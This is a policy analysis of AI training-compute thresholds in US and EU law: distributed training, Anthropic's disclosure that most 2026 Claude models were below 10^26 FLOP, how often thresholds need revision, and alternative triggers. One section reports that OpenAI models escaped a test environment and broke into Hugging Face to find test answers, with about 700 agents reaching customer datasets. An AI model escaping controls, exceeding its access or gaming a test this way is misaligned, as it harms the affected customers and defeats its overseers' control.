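Electricity supply is the main reason to spread a training run across many sites. A utility that can't supply several gigawatts in one place may be able to supply a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. To test the idea, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. In about 100 days, the run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the threshold in the American state laws. Communication between sites would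 add at most five days, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

A cluster rule would cover such a run, because its sites would be very large. The smallest would use 300 megawatts, or 3% of the total power, and could perform roughly 6 × 10^20 operations a second, six times the limit in the revoked order. An inspector at one site couldn't tell how large the whole run was, but the company would have the records for all 23 sites, so a regulator with the legal power to demand them could add up the total.

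Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power for one. Linked sites need permits from more authorities, add points of failure and complicate the engineering. A future training method might also need faster communication than linked sites can provide.

### How large volunteer networks could become

Networks that pool other people's machines are much smaller, but they have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used by the largest of these projects rose 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years.

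Training runs spread across many sites would reach the legal thresholds well before they caught up with the frontier, because the thresholds don't rise with it. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, growth of 20-fold a year would take the largest run past 10^25 in spring 2027 and past 10^26 around the end of that year. But compute rose only eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would pass the two thresholds in early 2028 and mid-2029. The lack of a larger public run since March also suggests a slowdown, since growth of 20-fold a year would have raised the record about ninefold by December.

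Epoch AI looked at other networks to gauge the upper limit. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A training run at that speed would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold but well below the American one. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's figures directly, because training an AI model involves very different computation. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI hardware might support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's operators earn money from their machines, so an AI network would need comparable rewards to grow that large. Contributors to Covenant-72B did receive payment, through a blockchain.

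Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because separate machines can generate attempts at tasks and send back only the results. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the original model, although the distributed method may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. In 2025 the company had hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year.

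### Checking a run without a single site

The total compute of a distributed run is harder to verify mainly because the evidence is in several places. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as a monitoring method that governments could use now. But each company's records cover only its own machines, and nobody combines the records. Billing records also don't cover developers that own their hardware.

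The compute used by the volunteer projects is unusually easy to estimate, because their organisers publish the size of the model, the amount of data and often the model itself. Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train Covenant-72B more reliably than that used for GPT-4.5. However, the organisers publish these details voluntarily, and a regulator couldn't assume that every future network would do the same.

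A regulator also needs someone to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks in which participants coordinate directly, because no operator could stop a training run or answer for the model. They found that no project worked entirely this way by mid-2025. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join, but its developers chose the data and changed the training schedule partway through, so it had an identifiable organiser.

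Current laws would still fit such a project poorly. If a network crossed the threshold in California's or New York's law, its organiser could argue that the participants had used the compute, and each participant could argue that its own share was much smaller. Even if the organiser counted as the developer, it would probably have too little revenue to face the heavier duties and the civil penalties. The EU's duties would apply regardless of its revenue.

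Barnett regards distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitoring smaller ones, which would make inspections more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, or intelligence agencies could search for the projects directly. Barnett's proposed regime would also restrict research that advances distributed training. That would be costly for companies such as Google, which use the same research to keep large data centres running when chips fail.

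These measures are designed for a regime that bans dangerous training, and current evidence gives less reason to use them under laws that mainly require reports and tests. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if volunteer networks stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. They also think such networks could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and let people contribute private data to training without handing it over. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any better method the networks invent and have far more chips to use it on.

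Efficiency gains could make small networks more important even if the networks stop growing. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, then in about 2.8 years developers will be able to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today with no more compute than Covenant-72B used. If it falls tenfold each year, they will be able to do so in 16 months. A few dozen participants could then train a model that capable without approaching either legal threshold or owning a cluster large enough to draw an inspection.

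## What the 10^26 threshold covered and missed in 2026

Anthropic, like the volunteer networks, has trained models below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Some had used much less compute than the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing this, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

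California's SB 53 was the only state law with a 10^26 threshold in force in 2026. If McCandlish is right, most of that year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under the law. Anthropic would still be covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a report with each release and to report safety incidents apply only to frontier models, so a company can have a safety framework and still release a very capable model to which neither duty applies.

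### What Anthropic did not disclose

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the models below the threshold. "Most" could mean just over half of the year's releases or nearly all of them.

The statement also leaves the counting method mostly unexplained. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified on X that the figure includes post-training, which covers reinforcement learning. This removes the most obvious objection, that a figure for pretraining alone would reveal little about the legal total. The clarification doesn't settle whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission includes and the state laws don't mention.

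It is also unclear how Anthropic counted models that it built on earlier ones. The state laws count later training together with the original run, so a company that counted only the new training for each release could class a model as below the threshold when its legal total was above it. This may be a practical problem, because Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of leading models, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining existing models.

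Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on the same day. Researchers could learn a lot by matching each model's loss to its compute, but they can't do that without compute totals for each model.

### Outside estimates of the Claude models

In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.0 possibly did too. He thinks the statement is consistent with higher totals for the Mythos and Fable models, which include Anthropic's strongest, and probably for Opus 5.5.

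These are one person's guesses, and the disclosure had just shown an earlier one to be too high. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. That assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the statement, he lowered the estimates to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The standard formula shows how much difference this makes:

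before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The new figure is about a quarter of the old one, which puts it below the 10^26 threshold instead of above it. But it covers only pretraining. Even if it is right, the model's total is below 10^26 only if later training added less than about 37% to that figure.

Nesov also changed his hardware assumptions. He now guesses that the training used the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, half his earlier figure, and that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, not 8-bit as he had assumed. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, could still get the legal total wrong by a factor of two.

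The commenter backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers share their training methods publicly on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, more clusters can use those methods than they assumed. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause in AI development would have to be shorter.

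Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That is a reasonable defence of monitoring for now, but it is little reassurance about the legal threshold, because any further gain in efficiency would put a model as capable as Fable 5.0 below it.

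### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents, working copies of the models, took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

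OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Reporting threshold" could refer to the compute used to train the models, the harm they did, or both.

A developer has to report an event under SB 53 only if it involves a frontier model and also fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident. McCandlish has said that relying on 10^26 alone left the break-in outside the law. But he has also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he can hardly know the totals for two experimental OpenAI models. They may well have been below the threshold, but no published figure confirms it.

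The evidence that the break-in failed the second test is much stronger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law reserves that term for far larger events, which kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The hardest part to rule out covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, since OpenAI's agents did get around controls. But the behaviour must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The state evidently did not think the break-in qualified.

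OpenAI's own proposals also point to the definition. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI had its own reasons for asking, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who suggested that stricter rules could hold back its competitors. Still, OpenAI knows how much compute its models used, and its proposals would leave the compute threshold unchanged.

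The definition was therefore probably enough to keep the break-in outside SB 53, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it. Because both tests must be met, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report if California had set the threshold at 10^25 and changed nothing else.

On 16 November, California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which depends on training compute. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, the break-in was the most visible of many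 events that a reporting law might have been expected to catch.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53, though it also seeks restitution and the surrender of profits. General laws of this kind, like penalties for recklessly supplying chemicals, mostly apply after the harm is done.

### Disagreement over whom the law covers

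The Midas Project, a watchdog group, treats OpenAI as subject to SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's accusation that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. This is consistent with the state's position on the break-in, because OpenAI can be a large frontier developer on account of one model while another of its models is too small, or an incident too mild, for the law to apply.

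Press accounts often blur that distinction. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the duty to publish a safety framework as applying to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, without mentioning compute. A company with $10 billion in revenue would have no duties under SB 53 if it had not trained, and did not intend to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but a reader of that description would conclude that the law covers every large AI company. The omission made little difference when outsiders assumed that all leading models were far above the threshold, but McCandlish's disclosure makes it more serious.

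The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published three weeks before the disclosure, says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies such rules should cover. It also says the state needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

### California's own review

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws on 18 September, after the break-in. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out two months later. The official summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes shutdown powers, independent testing and wider incident reporting, but makes no finding on whether 10^26 is the right threshold. It also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. The compute threshold would be irrelevant to standards that applied to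 every company, though a legislature would probably exempt some.

Governor Newsom may not have been looking for a new compute threshold. His order sought recommendations on independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, ways to shut models down and incident reporting, but not on the threshold (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Department of Technology must separately advise the legislature on the definition of a frontier model, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will receive them along with the November report, which he has promised to work on with the legislature from January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

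### The case for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and described its threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, so a threshold of 10^26 can miss powerful models. He expects the problem to grow as AI does more of the algorithm research, because capability could then rise faster even if training runs did not get much larger. He still regards compute as an essential input, but wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

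He also says that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its capable models would be between 10^25 and 10^26. It can't confirm this because it has no access to its competitors' figures.

A proposal that burdens the company making it deserves some extra credit, but not much in this case. If Anthropic has a model above 10^26, it already needs a safety framework and a system for reporting incidents. Extending them to several more models would cost far less than setting them up, which a competitor crossing the threshold for the first time would have to do.

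Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also leave gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would probably remain below it, and rising efficiency could cancel out the tenfold reduction within a year or two.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has been the most prominent critic of the 10^25 threshold. In October he attacked a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that used the figure. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he said that the leading models were at roughly 10^27, about 100 times above the threshold. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his view that large laboratories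 could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, which would give the large laboratories a competitive advantage.

This argument is strongest as a prediction. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could already afford. More small companies will cross 10^25 as chips get cheaper.

But if California lowered its threshold and kept its revenue test, those companies would have only the law's lighter duties. McCandlish's recommendation also concerns large developers. Sacks's objection is stronger against a law without a revenue test, such as the EU's, which has applied at 10^25 since August 2025. Developers that offer models above that threshold in Europe already have duties there, so an American threshold at the same level would add less to their costs than Sacks implies.

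### Two figures that outsiders can't reconcile

Sacks's figure for leading models is at least ten times McCandlish's for most of the 2026 Claude models. Both could be right. McCandlish said "most," so some Claude models may be exceptions, and Sacks may have been thinking of other companies, whose methods could be less efficient. They may also have counted compute differently. The report of Sacks's remarks names no models and gives no source for 10^27.

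Nesov's guesses fall between the two. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, it used 30 times the proposed threshold rather than 100 times. He expects about 1.5 × 10^27 operations for the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, so Sacks's figure may fit the next generation better than the current one.

The choice of threshold depends heavily on whose compute estimate is closer, and American lawmakers are debating it without the data to tell. If the models that matter all take around 10^27 operations to train, the existing threshold covers them with a tenfold margin, and a lower one would mostly add models that don't need oversight. If many of them take less than 10^26, the existing threshold already misses them.

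Under its notification rule, the European Commission should already have the numbers that Anthropic withheld from the public for Claude models that fall between the two thresholds and are covered by the EU's law.

### Whether developers stay below on purpose

Nothing public shows that any developer has kept a model below 10^26 to avoid the law. Anthropic had an ordinary financial reason to use less compute. By the 2024 estimate, halving a 10^26 run saves about $35 million, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company trying to avoid the law would also be unlikely to disclose where its models stood relative to the threshold and ask for one that would cover more of them.

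If Fable is above 10^26, Anthropic would have gained little by keeping its other models below the threshold, because it would still be a large frontier developer. A company that could keep every model below 10^26 has a stronger incentive to do so, because SB 53 would not apply to it at all, whatever its revenue.

One sign of deliberate avoidance would be a cluster of models just under the threshold, with few just over it. McCandlish's remark that some Claude models used much less than 10^26 is weak evidence against avoidance by Anthropic. There is no evidence either way for other developers. When American drug producers spread their purchases of cold medicine across many buyers, the police at least had pharmacy logbooks to search. California has no equivalent record of training runs, so a company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the law would look the same as one that had finished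 training.

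## How often a compute threshold needs revision, and who can change it

California adopted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released the following year were below that threshold. How soon a government can correct a threshold depends on how often someone reviews it and how long a change takes to become law.

### The drift between revisions

Suppose a regulator reviews a threshold every τ years, and each new number takes effect L years after the review. When a number takes effect, the evidence behind it is already L years old. The number then stays in force for τ years, so by the end its evidence is τ + L years old. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen over that time by a factor of:

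drift = g^(τ + L)

With a yearly review and a six-month delay, the drift is about 5 if g is 3 and about 32 if g is 10. Both values of g are well within the range of published estimates. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of one review would take only 1.9 × 10^25 (g = 3) or 3.2 × 10^24 (g = 10) by the time the next threshold applied.

| Review and delay | τ + L | Drift if g = 3 | Drift if g = 10 |
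|---|---|---|---|
| Every two months, six-month delay | 8 months | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Yearly, six-month delay | 18 months | 5.2 | 32 |
| Yearly, one-year delay | 2 years | 9 | 100 |
| Every three years, six-month delay | 3.5 years | 47 | 3,200 |

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that US officials consider whether to update their threshold at least every couple of months. That would help a lot, but even a regulator that reviewed the number continuously would face a drift of g^L, which only faster lawmaking could reduce. For a six-month delay, this drift is 1.7 if g is 3 and 3.2 if g is 10.

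If the regulator sets the number lower to begin with, leaving a margin of a factor of m, the longest safe interval between reviews is:

τ = ln m / ln g − L

With a tenfold margin and a six-month legal delay, that is about 19 months if g is 3 and six months if g is 10. If g is 60, the highest published estimate, it is only about three weeks, because the delay uses up nearly all of the margin.

Six months would be fast for chemical controls, since the UN's 2024 listings took effect eight and a half months after the vote. The full delay in listing a chemical is closer to τ + L, because it also includes the time before anyone decides to act. Some legal delay is useful, though, because developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changed overnight could impose new duties on a company halfway through a run.

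### Who can change each number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new vote on the AI Act. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission also uses delegated acts to update the EU's precursor lists. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission must first consult national experts and draft the text, so even the fastest change would probably take about six months.

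Revising the threshold could easily take longer, as the Commission's slow listing of nine drug precursors showed. The AI Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to review it.

California has a fixed review schedule, but the agency that does the review can't change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and only the legislature can act on the advice. SB 53 gives some idea of how long that takes. According to AGORA, a legislator introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it took effect just under a year later. If a bill based on the department's first report kept to the same timetable, the new number would apply from January 2028. That one-year delay gives a drift of 9 if g is 3, assuming the legislature acts on the first report.

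The California Department of Technology may also be working from old evidence. It said it would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed how much compute its models used. The law requires the department to assess recent developments as well, so it can still consider the disclosure, but it has only four weeks to do so.

California legislators twice considered letting an agency update the definition. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update it by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Companies had some reason to object, since an agency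 with this power could extend the law to new developers without a vote, but removing it added months to every revision.

The 10^26 figure is also part of the statute in New York and Illinois, so changing it would ordinarily take another act of the legislature. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the law, but an agency can't normally replace a number set by statute.

New York has shown that a legislature can revise such a law quickly. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models and applied only where the compute had cost at least $100 million. The amendments that aligned the act with California's law removed both provisions in March 2026, before any of the act's duties had begun, but kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Removing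 the provision on distilled models probably mattered more than a modest change to the threshold would have.

Matching definitions make compliance easier, but they also make it harder for any one state to change its own. California's department must consider the thresholds in federal law and align with a federal definition where doing so is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. Maldonado notes that a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26. If Congress passed it, California would have a legal reason to keep that threshold even if its own evidence supported a different one.

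No government had revised any of these thresholds by early December 2026. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, so if g has been 3 since then, a capability that needed 10^25 operations at the time now needs about a thirteenth as many. The American threshold dates from October 2023, so under the same assumption, a capability that needed that much compute then now needs about a thirtieth as much.

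The federal government dropped its own thresholds without revising them. The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to update the number regularly, but the order lasted less than 15 months. In January 2025 the Biden administration used 10^26 operations again to define which models an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, would control. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

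### The record of chip export controls

Revision can be slow even when an agency can act without a legislature, as US controls on chip exports show. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China chips above certain performance limits. About a month later it became public that the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which it had designed to fall below those limits. Another such chip, the H800, followed in early 2023. On 17 October 2023 the department revised the limits to cover both.

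Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. The government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, almost 18 months after the revision.

The Commerce Department can issue export rules without asking for public comment, so very little of this time was legal delay. In the formula, L was close to zero, and τ was about a year the first time and a year and a half the second. The Commission could likewise have a quick procedure for changing its AI threshold and still take years to use it.

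The government later loosened its controls. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license H20 sales again, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. An administration that can change a control quickly can loosen it as well as tighten it, which may be one reason to leave decisions about a threshold to the legislature.

Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to design around a limit than AI developers have had so far. A chip above the export limits lost most of its Chinese market, whereas the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only has to produce some reports and a safety framework. If a law banned models above a threshold, or made them wait for approval, developers would have more reason to design around it as Nvidia did.

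### Why the pressures conflict

Frequent revision is useful only if the regulator knows whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but the largest training runs have also been growing by a factor of four or five a year, which puts more models above any fixed threshold and is a reason to raise it.

Starting from a threshold of 10^25, a regulator that wants to keep covering the same capability might divide the number by three each year, while one that wants to keep covering only the leading models might multiply it by 4.6, the growth rate in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). After two years, their thresholds would be 1.1 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^26, which differ by a factor of about 190.

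The AI Act gives some support to both. It names algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, which suggests lowering it. But it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean that the threshold should move with the frontier. The Act also mentions improvements in hardware. They think this may be a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. If the Commission raised the threshold for that reason, it would reduce paperwork but accept more risk.

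California's law is ambiguous in a similar way. It directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The threshold should probably go up if the frontier means the largest training runs, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests it should come down if the frontier means the most capable models.

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may get better at defending itself against a capability while the compute needed to reach it falls.

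### How many models the thresholds cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is the most detailed forecast of how many models will exceed each threshold. The researchers assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, and that training released models would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to the few largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, and the last counts only that year's new models.

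| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's forecast is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80. The agreement is less reassuring because both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also checked its method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. Every count fell within its intervals, but the paper had used data from those years to build the model.

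Later model releases are a better test of the forecast. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 or more, and another 22 that might be. That fits the forecast for the end of the year. Only two models had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, was speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The forecast range was 3 to 11, though developers still had half a year to release more.

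Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for late 2026, so the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 remains unchecked. It may be too high, since McCandlish said, according to IT之家, that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers the compute from test scores, which overstates the figure for companies that train more efficiently than others. In tests on models with known totals, the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

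The forecast number of models isn't a direct measure of a regulator's workload either. Some of the models are available only in China, where neither EU nor American law would apply. Several models may also belong to one company, which needs only one safety framework for all of them.

Lowering a threshold can still add many models at once. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database contained 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The true numbers at the lower levels were higher, because the database leaves out many smaller models. Anthropic supports lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, and David Sacks opposes it. On the median forecast, this change would roughly triple the number of models covered at the end of 2026, from 24 to 77.

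### Scheduled review and automatic adjustment

The simplest remedy is to give someone the job of reviewing the threshold and the power to change it. In 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) advised California to combine periodic reviews with a statement of the law's purpose and an updater with the necessary information and expertise. California adopted the reviews and the statement of purpose but didn't give the reviewer the power to update the threshold. The information may be the hardest part to supply. The reviewer needs to know how much compute recent models took and what they can do, but California doesn't collect compute figures. The European Commission normally gets them only for models above its threshold, although models just below it matter most in deciding whether to lower it.

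Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that the power to update a threshold would be enough, because deciding on new criteria may be difficult. The wide range of estimates for g supports this doubt, since two competent reviewers could look at the same studies and recommend numbers that differ by a factor of ten.

A legislature could avoid the delay by writing the change into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers would know the number years ahead, and no official would have to measure anything. But the legislature would have to choose g at the start, and any error would compound each year. If the law assumed a g of 3 and the true value was 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. The reverse error would make it 37 times too low, and it would cover many harmless models. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to override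 even an automatic threshold. That would bring back some of the delay, but only when the formula goes wrong.

### A threshold relative to the largest models

A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. A regulator might set the threshold every three months, based on the largest model known at the time. This should keep the regulator's workload steady. In the forecast, the median number of new models covered each year stays between 14 and 16 through 2028, while the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP more than triples.

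The regulator would need a reliable compute figure for the largest model, and only its developer has one. An error in that figure would shift the threshold for everyone.

Even with perfect data, one company's training run could raise a relative threshold enough to exempt its competitors' models. Before February 2025, the largest model for which Epoch AI had an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5 × 10^24. Then xAI released Grok 3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, matched Grok 3 on Scher's index, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25. It would therefore have been exempt, although the rule had covered much weaker models two weeks earlier.

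*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense if the main worry is unfamiliar capabilities, since these should appear first in the leading models. It makes much less sense for a known danger such as help with building weapons, because a model that can provide that help remains just as dangerous after larger models are built.

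### Counting effective compute

The remaining option is to base the threshold on effective compute, which adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in efficiency. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, using methods nine times as efficient as those of an agreed starting date, the model's effective compute is 2.7 × 10^26. The legal number could then stay fixed as methods improved.

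Effective compute is hard to use in a threshold because the rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. If efficiency is multiplied each year by a factor g of between 2 and 10, it rises by a factor of 4 to 100 over two years, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could have an effective compute of anywhere from 1.2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27. An industry-wide average would also understate the effective compute of the most efficient developers, so each company would have to measure its own gain. It could do that properly only after training, and it would have an incentive to report a low figure. To check the figure, a regulator would need details of the company's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

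Researchers also disagree about which measure of performance to use and whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators not to use effective compute for now, though they thought it suited companies' internal safety policies, where those measuring it have full access. They suggested that a standard set of benchmarks might eventually allow wider use, much as a standard basket of goods lets statisticians track prices.

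Of these remedies, a falling threshold that a regulator can override seems the most practical for a law that imposes duties. It needs less secret information than a relative threshold or effective compute, and its errors are easier to correct than those of a fixed formula. As the threshold fell, it would cover a growing number of older and weaker models, though the EU's existing exemption could release them. The Commission would then have to decide many more exemption requests, and it would need a different test for them if it wanted to keep covering dangerous models that are not among the most advanced.

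## Triggers that do not rest on compute alone

Even a well-maintained compute threshold covers only models that take a lot of compute to train, and the most capable models may not always be among them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. Lawmakers therefore have reason to consider triggers based on the company, its models' capabilities, or past incidents.

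Officials would learn about most of these triggers later than about compute, and they could check several only with help from inside the company.

| Trigger | When officials can know it | Who can check it | How it can fail | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Cloud provider, or an auditor with the developer's records | Misses capable models trained efficiently | Developers of large models |
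| Company revenue | After the financial year | Financial auditors | Misses well-funded companies with few sales | Large companies, even if their models are harmless |
| Research spending | From budgets, or after the year | Financial auditors | Misses cheap methods such as distillation | Companies with large research budgets |
| Capability tests | Partway through training or later | Testers with access to the model | Tests understate what a model can do | Every developer that has to run the tests |
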